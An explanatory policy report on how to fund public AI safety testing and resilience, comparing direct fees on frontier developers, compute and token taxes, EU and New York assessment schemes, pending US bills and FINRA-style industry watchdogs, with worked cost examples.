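# Paying for public AI safety and resilience: levies, fees, windfall shares and the separation of the fund from the regulator

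## What the money would pay for and who could control it

A public AI safety and resilience fund is public money that a law reserves for AI safety research, AI model testing and resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm involving AI. Britain and the United States currently fund their public testing bodies mostly from ordinary budgets. Proposals for a fund would instead raise the money from the AI industry through charges on computing power, licence fees, penalties, royalties on government contracts or shares of very large profits. Their supporters disagree about who should pay and, separately, about who should control the money.

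### What a fund would buy

Governments already do one part of this work, model testing. Testers get access to a model, often before its release, and check whether it could help someone, for example, make a biological weapon or break into a company network. In the United States, this is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In Britain, the AI Security Institute does it. The work is slow. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that in 2026 estimated the cost of CAISI's duties, describes evaluators trying one arrangement of software tools after another to bring out a model's full ability. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to find out whether it solved a task by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty.

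A fund could also give grants for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The British institute already runs a small grant scheme for AI security research. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a budget of £5 million, enough for 25 grants at the maximum of £200,000.

Resilience covers measures that help no matter which model causes the harm. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes several examples from a British package of October 2026. Biological defence gets £165 million, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. A "National Cyber Shield" gets £60 million, and a centre that will look for weaknesses in the software of critical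 infrastructure gets £70 million.

Incident response, which means containing an attack or accident once it has begun, is cheaper and easier to overlook. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) counts it among the key capacities a government needs. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, asks for an information-sharing centre for AI threats. In the version IFP describes, a bank or power company would report an AI-enabled attack to the centre, which would warn everyone else so they could patch the same vulnerability.

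The British package includes £295 million for biological and cyber items and an extra £120 million for the institute that tests models. A fund that covers resilience would therefore need to be much larger than a fund for testing, and it is hard to estimate the cost of a "safety" proposal that doesn't specify which of these it covers.

### Why markets pay too little for it

Suppose a station that checks a city's sewage for new viruses costs £1 million a year, and early warning of an outbreak is worth £5 a year to each of a million residents. The station is worth five times its cost, but a company would struggle to make money running it. Once a warning is out, every resident can act on it, including those who never paid, so each does best by letting the others pay. Economists call such a service a public good, because people can use it without paying and one person's use takes nothing from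 anyone else. The standard way to fund one is to make everybody contribute.

Much of what a fund would buy would also benefit people who did not pay for it. If testers find that a model gives real help with pathogens, their finding protects people who have never heard of the model. Any developer can use a published method for testing or aligning models, including those who spent nothing on it. Competition worsens the shortage of such work because companies keep much of what they know about their best models secret. IFP therefore argues for a government team that produces "answers the market won't".

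A second reason for underspending is that developers do not bear all the costs when their AI systems cause harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys the externalities of AI, which are costs that fall on third parties without compensation and that market prices do not reflect. When criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the developer may lose customers or pay damages, but the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to spend on safety only up to the amount that a failure would cost the company, even though the total harm is greater.

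The case for public funding does not cover everything. A bank, for example, has a strong motive to buy its own cyber defences. According to IFP, industry is already good at measuring the general capabilities of models, and IFP assigns few government staff to that task.

The public-goods argument shows only that people must pay collectively, which they could do through income tax. The case for charging the AI industry in particular needs a further premise, such as that whoever creates a risk should pay to guard against it, or that whoever gains most from AI can best afford to pay. Faivre and Cen give three purposes for an AI tax: to discourage harmful activity by putting a price on it, to redistribute gains and costs, and to pay for oversight. These purposes can conflict. A tax that succeeds in discouraging an activity raises less revenue as a result, which is a problem if a safety institute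 depends on that revenue.

### What governments spend now

CAISI has about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is that year's half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. Outside estimates of what the center needs, including IFP's and Sexton's, are several times higher. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), also proposes an enlarged "CAISI+". The British figures come from budget plans that the science ministry published a year before the October package (DSIT, 2025).

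| Body or plan | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | about $15 million | IFP |
| CAISI, White House request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | IFP |
| CAISI, basic testing only (estimate) | $26 million a year | IFP |
| CAISI, all its assigned duties (estimate) | $84 million a year | IFP |
| CAISI, minimum for mandatory vetting of models | $100 million a year | Sexton |
| "CAISI+" | $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up | FAS |
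| UK AI Security Institute, 2025/26 | £66 million | DSIT |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million a year, before the extra £120 million | DSIT, HM Treasury |

Most of IFP's $84 million would pay for staff, at about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. IFP sets computing at 8% of the staff bill, or roughly $6 million. The largest task, developing tests and standards, would cost $24.6 million. Running the tests and monitoring the field would cost another $13.7 million.

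Congress has moved slowly towards these sums. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that would establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Some members wanted to authorise closer to $100 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a procedural rule prevented this, because such a bill cannot exceed the appropriations committee's ceiling, which was $20 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its 2027 spending bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate sum for CAISI. The final figures are not settled. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the government is running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026.

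According to Transformer, the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratio is consistent with the institute's £66 million in 2025/26. The extra £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) would widen the gap. Spread evenly over the four years to 2029/30, it would raise the institute's funding from £60 million a year to £90 million.

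OpenAI and Anthropic together offered up to £200 million of free model use to the new British biosecurity laboratory alone, which is more than the institute's planned core budget for three years. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value, but industry is already contributing to public resilience in kind, on terms that it can decline to renew.

### Taxes, fees and earmarks

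A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry or activity, and it can be either a tax or a fee. Faivre and Cen take their definition of a tax from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries: "compulsory, unrequited payments" to government. Unrequited means that the payer gets nothing specific in return. A driver who pays fuel tax, for example, is not buying a particular stretch of road. A fee pays for a service or a permission, as when a traveller pays for a passport. An AI developer might pay a fee for a licence, or for the hours that a regulator spends reviewing its model.

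Whether a charge is a fee or a tax limits what it can fund. A fee is naturally limited to the cost of the service, and a developer could fairly object if its "review fee" paid for sewage monitoring in Leeds. A tax has no such limit, but a legislature has to pass it. Faivre and Cen observe that a tax can be easier than a fee to introduce in the United States, because Congress can pass tax measures by simple majority under a procedure called budget reconciliation. A charge may be called a fee and still be a tax. If every large developer must pay it each year whether or not the regulator does anything for them, it is a tax by the OECD's test.

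Any tax needs a rate and a base, which is the thing being taxed. For AI, a common candidate for the base is compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run models. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Lawmakers already use compute to identify frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. For example, a rule may apply only above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute, often combined with a revenue test. At an invented rate of one dollar per 10^20 FLOP, a developer would owe $1 million for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The cloud company that rents out the chips might hand over the money on the developer's behalf, much as a shop hands over sales tax. The developer's customers might bear the cost through higher prices.

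Earmarking means reserving the revenue of a charge for one purpose by law. Faivre and Cen warn that without it, the money can go to unrelated public spending, but earmarking also takes away a government's freedom to respond when needs change. IFP estimates that NIST's leadership, for example, has wide discretion over roughly 70% of the account of about $1.1 billion that pays for its laboratories, so it could move millions to CAISI, or later take them away, without waiting for Congress.

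### Four jobs, and what "separate" means

Any charge needs somebody to set the rate, collect the payments, hold the money and decide how to spend it. One body can do all four jobs, or several can divide them. For the American fuel tax, Congress sets the rate, the Internal Revenue Service collects the payments, the Treasury keeps the Highway Trust Fund's account, and Congress and the Department of Transportation divide the money among the states.

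The dispute in AI policy is about which of these jobs to keep from the regulator, the public body that sets or enforces rules for developers. It stems from the fear of regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the industry it oversees. Sexton raises a similar worry about private auditors, who could end up approving AI companies without real scrutiny if those companies also pay them.

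A regulator that sets the rate and keeps the proceeds can raise the charge to enlarge its budget, or lower it to stay on good terms with the companies. Holding the money protects a regulator from yearly budget fights but makes its payroll depend on how well the firms it regulates are doing. If it decides the spending, it may favour its own testing programme over a disease laboratory, or friendly researchers over its critics. Who collects the money matters least, because tax authorities already have the auditors to do it and a regulator would give up little by leaving it to them.

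"Separate from the regulator" can accurately describe quite different arrangements. Under one, the tax office collects a charge and the treasury holds it, but the regulator chooses who gets the grants. Under another, the regulator sets and collects the charge, then passes all the money to an independent board to spend.

Separating the fund from the regulator is hardly an issue at present for the two testing bodies, because neither has direct regulatory powers, as Transformer points out. That could change under the Great American AI Act, a draft bill that would have CAISI license the auditors who check frontier developers. A fund that paid CAISI would then be paying something close to a regulator.

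Avoiding industry money does not guarantee independence from the government either. CAISI is publicly funded. Transformer reports that the White House removed its new head four days into the job in April 2026, and that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. In the autumn the office took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, following an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), that replaced the term "artificial intelligence". By November its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A board separate from the regulator would not solve this problem if the president could dismiss its members at will.

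There are five main views on who should pay. The first is that frontier developers should cover the cost of their own regulator through licence fees or yearly assessments. The second is that computing should be taxed and the revenue put into a fund that the regulator does not run. The third is that the public should share in any extremely large profits companies make and pay for safety from its share. Its supporters include those who favour windfall clauses, which are binding promises by companies to give away part of such profits. The fourth is that the money should come from penalties on companies that break the rules and from royalties on government AI contracts. The fifth is that governments need no special charge and should pay for this work from general taxation.

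## The view that developers should pay their regulator

Supporters of direct fees want companies that train frontier models to pay for public oversight, as they already pay for chips, electricity and engineers. Developers would pay the regulator directly, and the money would not have to pass through a legislature's yearly budget.

### The case for direct fees

Supporters argue that it is fair for developers to pay because they create the need for inspection and earn money from the models inspected. A taxpayer who never uses a model gains nothing from inspecting it except protection against a risk that somebody else created. The cost would also be small next to the industry's income. A regulator that cost $100 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of an industry that earned $100 billion.

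Fees can also rise with the regulator's workload. A legislature that sets a 2027 budget in 2026 has to guess how many models developers will release and how many accidents they will report. If the reports double, a regulator with a fixed budget falls behind, whereas one that recovers its costs from developers can hire more reviewers and charge developers more. CAISI, the American testing office, has a fixed budget, which Congress has still not settled for fiscal 2027, though that year began in October.

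Another argument for charging developers is the high pay of AI engineers. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the going rate for high-quality AI engineers at roughly $1 million a year. A hundred of them would cost $100 million a year, nearly three times as much per person as IFP assumed for CAISI's technical staff. Few legislatures would fund such salaries from general taxation, and the salaries are easier to defend when the companies that bid them up also pay them. Fee income is not enough by itself, because a regulator bound by the civil-service pay scale could have plenty of money and still be unable to hire. The law also has to exempt it from that scale.

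A fee covers only the regulator's own work, so resilience would still need another source of money. Critics also cite the fees drug companies pay for reviews of their medicines as a warning about regulators that depend on the companies they oversee.

### New York's assessments

New York has put the idea into law with its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

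The final wording of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including revenue unrelated to AI. The law applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited colleges in the state that do academic research.

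Only large frontier developers pay. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the required share". The Department of Financial Services divides the cost of administering the law, "including all direct and indirect costs", among these developers. The department already uses this method to bill the banks and insurers it regulates for its own running costs.

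The money will support a new office in the department. Frontier developers, large and small, must report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours. Large developers must also normally send it a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The office can write rules, and from 2028 it must publish a yearly report. Only large developers pay the assessment, so they will also cover the cost of handling smaller developers' incident reports.

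The assessments are pro rata, so each company pays in proportion to some measure, which the statute does not name. It could be revenue or the number of models, or the total could be split equally among the companies. Suppose the department chooses revenue, the office costs $10 million a year, and four invented companies qualify.

| Company | Revenue | Bill with four companies | Bill after A leaves |
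|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | $5 million | none |
| B | $30 billion | $3 million | $6 million |
| C | $15 billion | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| D | $5 billion | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Total | $100 billion | $10 million | $10 million |

At first each company pays 0.01% of its revenue. If A then withdraws its models from New York, the office still needs $10 million but can charge only the companies that remain, which have $50 billion of revenue, so the rate doubles to 0.02%. The office might save a little by no longer reading A's reports, but it would still need its lawyers, technical staff and reporting system.

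Dividing the office's cost pro rata protects its income better than charging a fixed percentage. At a fixed 0.01%, A's departure would have cut that income to $5 million. Under the pro rata method, B, C and D would cover the missing $5 million. They would have good reason to object to paying more because A chose to leave, and reason to ask why the office costs $10 million, since the statute doesn't cap its budget.

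The choice of measure matters most to the smallest payers. If the four companies split the cost equally, each would owe $2.5 million, which is 0.05% of D's revenue and 0.005% of A's. A fifth company with revenue just over $500 million would owe $2 million under equal shares, but only about $50,000 under revenue shares. Equal shares would therefore give a company near the threshold some incentive to stay below it.

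The penalty for not paying is weak. The office can impose a penalty equal to the assessment owed, which DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes as recovery of the unpaid amount. On that reading, a company loses little by refusing to pay until a hearing goes against it. The ban on operating a frontier model without paying is much stronger, but taking a widely used model away from New Yorkers would be a drastic response to a missed payment.

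### Europe's fee on large platforms

The closest working precedent in technology is the European Union's supervisory fee on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges these companies every year for the estimated cost of supervising them. The first year's fees totaled about €45 million, and EU rules reserve the proceeds for that supervision.

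The Commission divides the cost by users instead of revenue, so a service with twice as many users is charged twice the fee before a cap is applied. The cap limits each company's fee to 0.05% of its worldwide net income, roughly its profit, in the previous financial year. A company with a profit of €1 billion would pay at most €500,000, and a company that made a loss would pay nothing. The Commission divides any resulting shortfall among the other companies.

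Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, complained that loss-making platforms with many users were paying nothing while profitable ones made up the difference. The same would happen in the New York example if the state adopted a European cap and company A made a loss. B, C and D would cover A's $5 million, just as if A had left, until they reached their own caps. This would be a serious flaw in a charge on AI developers, because a developer can have tens of billions of dollars in revenue and still make a loss by spending more than that on computing. A cap based on revenue would avoid the problem.

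Meta and TikTok both challenged the fee in court, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decisions on what they owed for 2023. The deciding issue was how to count users. Platforms do this in different ways, so the Commission had applied its own common method and set it out in its decisions to each company. The court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

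The companies still had to pay the fee, because the court kept the decisions in force for up to twelve months so that the Commission could correct the procedure. The Commission called the correction a formality and promised to put the method into a delegated act. Even so, two of the largest payers overturned their bills because the regulator had settled a key part of the formula in the wrong kind of document. New York's statute leaves even more of the formula open, since it specifies no measure at all. The department would be less vulnerable to a similar challenge if it set the measure by regulation before sending the first invoice.

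### Fee clauses in the federal bills

The most complete proposal in Congress for a direct fee is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), dated June. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. An authorisation only permits spending, and the appropriations committees would still have to provide the money, so the draft adds a second source that does not depend on them. CAISI's director could charge "reasonable fees" to large frontier developers, defined by the same thresholds as in New York, and to the private auditors that CAISI would license to check them.

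The Treasury would keep the fees in a separate account called the Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation Fund. The director could spend them "without further appropriation and without fiscal year limitation", so unspent money would carry over to the next fiscal year. The fees could not exceed CAISI's costs, and the director would have to set them through public notice and comment. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, CAISI could also pay critical technical experts more than the general federal scale allows.

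Despite its name, the account would be a regulator's operating budget. The director could spend it only on CAISI's listed duties, which include testing models and licensing auditors but not, for example, running a disease-surveillance network. The director would also set the rate, and the Treasury would only hold the money. The fee clause is optional, and it contains no rule on whether fees would replace part of the $100 million or add to it. A Congress looking for savings could cut its appropriation by the amount raised in fees.

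The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, involves much less money. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to committee on 23 July. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days, license auditors, review every incident report from a developer, and reconsider the law's thresholds at least every two years.

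The FRONTIER Act's only fee covers the cost of a register of large frontier developers, listing their names, addresses, main owners and contacts. With only a handful of companies to list, the register might need one or two clerks. The bill sets no fee for licensing auditors, reviewing incident reports or preparing emergency orders against dangerous models, and it authorises no appropriation for any of this work. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, contrasts the Under Secretary's long list of tasks with how little the bill does to establish the office.

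Some of the expensive work would move to private auditors. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed auditor, which would report on its safety practices at least every six months. The developer would be the auditor's client, so the government would need fewer inspectors. Sexton's worry about auditors who depend on the companies they examine applies here too. The bill addresses it by making independence from the AI industry a condition of the licence and requiring auditors to disclose where their money comes from.

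The introduced version could also have undercut New York's assessments. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that impose new risk disclosure, auditing or incident reporting obligations on developers. If courts had applied that to the RAISE Act, New York's office would have lost most of the duties for which it can bill developers, and the federal office replacing it would have had a fee for keeping a register. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's December 2026 survey, *The strongest AI bills yet*, reports that neither the revised version nor two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would override stronger state laws.

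Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Transformer reports that the bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. A fee suits licensing well because the applicant receives something specific in return and the regulator can record how many hours each application takes. The regulator would also have far more work than New York's, because it would have to test each model or check somebody else's tests rather than only read a report.

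The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The cost of an evaluator who works at one company is easy to assign to that company. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US federal bank regulator, similarly keeps examiners inside the largest national banks and is funded by assessments that banks pay. An AI regulator could charge developers the same way, but its evaluators would need expensive retraining or frequent replacement because frontier models, unlike a bank's books, change substantially every few months.

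### An industry-funded watchdog

Another version of this view would put the fee-funded body outside the government. The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation of American brokerage firms that writes and enforces rules for its members. The firms have to join and pay for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises it. Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing.

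In a July 2026 essay, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body of this kind under federal supervision. He told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year. According to Thomas, who had proposed the same structure in April, Google adopted the idea in a June policy paper, and days after Hassabis's essay Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-style AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

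Salaries are a large part of the appeal. A private body can pay an engineer $1 million, and Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let a civil servant earn that much. He grants that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency industry funding, freedom from the pay scale and faster rulemaking, but argues that it has never given one agency all three. The bank regulator has assessments and its own pay scale, and the Great American AI Act draft would give CAISI something similar, but neither gets near $1 million. How much this matters depends on whether a regulator must match developers' salaries or only come close enough to attract people who prefer public service.

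Thomas also argues that a private board would be outside the president's control. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, he writes, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a government regulator will follow the party in power. The White House's removal of CAISI's head after four days in April 2026 lends his argument some support. But a private board solves the problem only if it can also resist its members, and critics of the model fear that the industry would capture it or that it would stifle the industry with rules.

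Most of Thomas's design is meant to prevent capture. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three seats, as on FINRA's board, which has 12 public and 10 industry members. Developers would elect their governors jointly instead of holding one seat each. The supervising agency would approve the rules and the budget, and could write a rule itself if the body failed to produce one. However, a new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. Thomas wants this so that the industry will respect the people it elects, but it would also let a united industry bloc keep out anyone with a record of being hard on developers.

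To be useful, such a body would need both funding and the right to inspect models. A developer could pay its assessment in full and still refuse to hand over an unreleased model, or give testers a version with fewer abilities than the one its own staff use. Under Thomas's plan, models would have to pass safety evaluations even if a company used them only internally, and examiners could audit everything from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. These powers would need a statute. Until Congress passed one, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary body under the Defense Production Act and make compliance with its standards a condition of federal contracts. A developer that disliked the results could leave the voluntary body and withdraw both its money and access to its models, unless it valued the contracts more.

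Thomas would fund the budget itself through an assessment on compute providers rather than developers, and he expects the providers to pass the cost on to all their customers. The statute would set minimum and maximum rates, as percentages of spending on compute, to keep the body from being underfunded or growing without limit. The assessment would cover foreign and freely downloadable models whenever they ran on American machines, which a fee on large American developers would miss. Thomas also expects the wider base to weaken any single developer's hold over the budget, but the effect would be smaller than he suggests because Google and some other large compute providers also develop frontier models.

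## The view that computing should be taxed into a separate fund

Thomas would fund a watchdog through a charge on the industry's computing. Supporters of a separate fund also want to tax computing, but they would keep the revenue away from the regulator. The regulator would have its own budget, so its staff would gain nothing from a higher tax rate or a bigger AI industry. The fund could also pay for resilience, which a regulator's fees cannot.

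### The case for taxing computing

Supporters treat compute as a rough measure of danger. Developers have made models more capable largely by training them with more compute, and a more capable model can do more harm if criminals misuse it or its developers lose control of it. A tax would make a developer weigh some of that harm when it decides how large a model to train. Faivre and Cen call this the corrective purpose of an AI tax, and they would also accept a tax meant only to pay for oversight.

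The two aims require different rates. A corrective rate should equal the harm that one more unit of compute does to other people, which nobody can estimate well for frontier models. A rate meant to fund a testing programme only has to cover the programme's cost, and Faivre and Cen advise setting it no higher than that requires.

Computing is also easier to tax than most of what AI companies do. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they do it on expensive chips in large buildings. According to *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper that argues for research on taxing AI use, cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training or running finished models.

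The last argument for taxing computing is that it would raise money sooner than a tax on profits. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A developer that loses $10 billion a year still buys chips and electricity, so a tax on those would bring in money. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, makes the same argument for his own AI tax in an article reported by Common Dreams, saying it would work even if layoffs came before the AI companies' profits.

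### What to tax

A tax on computing could apply to the operations in a training run, the chips, the electricity they use or the output they produce. The choice determines who pays the tax and how a company might avoid it.

| Base | Who hands over the money | How to measure it | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above a threshold | The developer or its cloud provider | Chips × hours × operations per second, checked against cloud records | Split the run, do more of the work after training, or train abroad |
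| AI chips | The seller or importer | Invoices and customs records | Buy early, or rent chips in another country |
| Data-centre electricity | The data-centre operator or power company | Electricity meters | Move to another state or country |
| Tokens | The company that sells access to the model | Bills, checked against cloud records | Misreport the count, or run a downloaded model privately |

A chip tax would be the simplest to collect, since there are few sellers. But buyers pay it only once, so it would miss every chip already installed and encourage companies to stock up before it began. It would also tax chips used to render films as heavily as chips used to train frontier models.

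Electricity is the hardest tax base to misreport. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on it covers training, everyday use of models and computing that a company does in its own buildings. But electricity use is only loosely connected to risk. Data centres also stream films and store photographs, and separating the AI share of their electricity would be difficult. A more efficient chip would reduce the tax without making the model it trained any less dangerous.

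Another option is a sales tax on rented computing. Large developers could escape it by building their own data centres. A government could tax that private use too, but with no sale price to take a percentage of, it would have to charge a fixed amount per unit of computing.

Training compute is the tax base closest to supporters' concerns, because it singles out the largest models. It is also the base that companies can most easily rearrange on paper to lower their tax.

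### A levy on training compute

A levy on large training runs could use this formula:

levy = rate × price per FLOP × max(0, compute − threshold)

The last term is the compute above the threshold, or zero if the run stays below it. For example, the threshold might be 10^26 FLOP and the rate 5%, and a developer might train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If the developer achieves 40% of that, each chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour. Assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, 10^18 FLOP costs about $1.40 and the whole run costs about $700 million. The part above the threshold costs $560 million, so the developer owes $28 million. That is slightly more than the $26 million a year that IFP estimates CAISI needs for basic testing.

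The levy depends on the rent, so if newer chips halved the price per FLOP, the levy on the same run would fall to $14 million. A fixed charge per FLOP would not fall, but it would make up a growing share of the developer's costs as computing got cheaper. The law would also need a published price for developers that own their chips and pay no rent.

Taxing only the excess avoids a sudden jump in the bill. If crossing the threshold made the whole run taxable, a developer at exactly 10^26 FLOP would owe nothing, but one more operation would cost it $7 million. Many developers would stop just short of the threshold. Under the formula above, a run 2% over the threshold costs only $140,000 in tax, which is hardly worth avoiding. However, taxing only the excess shrinks the tax base, so it requires a higher rate. A tax on the whole $700 million run could raise the same $28 million at 4%.

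Large developers would still have reasons to rearrange their work.

| What the developer does | Levy |
|---|---|
| One run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP | $28 million |
| Two runs of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP | $21 million |
| Five runs of 10^26 FLOP | none |
| Moves 2 × 10^26 FLOP from training to inference | $14 million |
| Finds a method that needs half the compute | $10.5 million |

Developers would often gain little by splitting a training run to stay under a levy's threshold, because five small models cannot do the work of one large one. But they could split a run in name only, by training a model in stages and calling each stage a new model, or by passing a half-trained model to a sister company. New York's law partly deals with this by counting later fine-tuning towards a model's total. A levy could go further by adding up all the training a corporate group does in a year and applying a single threshold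 to the group.

Inference, the computing a model uses after training to answer questions, is harder to deal with. Some models give better answers when they compute for longer, so a developer can get more ability from a smaller training run. Developers also use existing models to write training material for new ones, and a law would have to specify whether that counts as training. Taxing inference as well would cover both cases, but the levy would then fall on every routine use of AI instead of on a few very large projects.

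Better algorithms would shrink the tax base even if nobody tried to avoid the tax. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a developer that learns to produce the same output with half the FLOP and so pays half the tax. A threshold makes the drop steeper, to more than 60% in the last row of the table. Developers often use the saved computing to train a still larger model, so revenue might grow anyway. A legislature could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but the levy would then apply to smaller companies too.

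### Token taxes and how to audit them

Irwin and colleagues prefer to tax tokens. They define a token tax as a surcharge on the use of a model at the point of sale. Under a 10% tax, a company selling $1 of tokens would owe $0.10. Small companies and sales to other businesses would be exempt. The tax owed would not fall when a developer found a more efficient algorithm, because customers would still be buying the same tokens. Revenue would go to the country where the user lives, even if the developer and its data centres were elsewhere. They want to replace revenue from taxes on wages that AI might eliminate, and do not propose a safety fund.

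A token is an awkward unit to tax because the number of tokens in the same sentence varies with the model and the language. A developer that wanted to pay less could report the fewest tokens into which a text can validly be divided, substitute a cheaper model for the one it claimed to be running, or leave out the hidden tokens a model produces while reasoning. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company check these reports in stages.

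1. In a black-box audit, the cloud company compares the developer's reported count with its own usage records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the developer pays a norm-based tax, calculated from the average number of tokens that such a model uses in a given language. Norway taxes oil in a similar way, using standard prices in place of the prices that companies report.
3. If the norm also fails, an outside auditor does a white-box audit, with access to the model's internal workings.

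Irwin and colleagues describe the first two stages as unsolved problems, so a token tax introduced now would have to start with the most intrusive stage. They suggest several lines of research, including statistical watermarks in a model's output and secure hardware that can confirm a token count without revealing the customer's data. None would deal with a company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines, because no cloud company would have a record of the use. For that case they suggest an international register of advanced chips.

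Irwin and colleagues' plan relies heavily on cloud companies being independent of the AI developers they audit. Google, for example, would sometimes audit its own models. The plan would impose the same duties on such a company, but duties alone would not give the tax office a second set of records to compare.

Much of this checking would be unnecessary if the tax were a percentage of the customer's bill. An inspector would need the invoices, as with any sales tax, but not the number of tokens. Token counts would still matter for free services and for subscriptions that bundle AI with other software. The simpler tax would be easy to run but would have little to do with risk, since a million tokens of holiday planning would be taxed the same as a million tokens of help with computer hacking. Faivre and Cen add that a token tax does not cover the training of frontier models.

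### Where existing charges send the money

Governments have begun to tax the physical infrastructure behind AI. In 2026, Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax on data centres' electricity consumption, which Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first of its kind in the United States. The usual argument for such taxes is that data centres burden the people who live near them. In Ohio, for example, the power company AEP told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A safety fund that relied on an electricity tax would have to compete with those households for the revenue.

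The federal government has also taken a share of some chip sales. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December it offered to allow sales of the more powerful H200 for 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in January 2026 the administration imposed the 25% as an import tariff instead, on chips that passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. Tariff revenue normally goes into the government's general account and is not reserved for AI safety. The arrangement also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales it had restricted on security grounds.

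The most detailed bill to tax AI use is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Casar and two other House Democrats introduced on 6 August. A large AI company would owe the higher of two amounts. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), these start at 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%.

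Having two measures makes the tax harder to avoid. A company that sold all its tokens for $10 billion would owe $300 million, because 3% of its revenue is more than 2% of the tokens' value. If it gave most of them away and earned only $4 billion, 3% of its revenue would be $120 million, but it would still owe $200 million based on the tokens' value. Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a separate rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company using such a model would pay only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs, which tax inspectors might find hard to prove.

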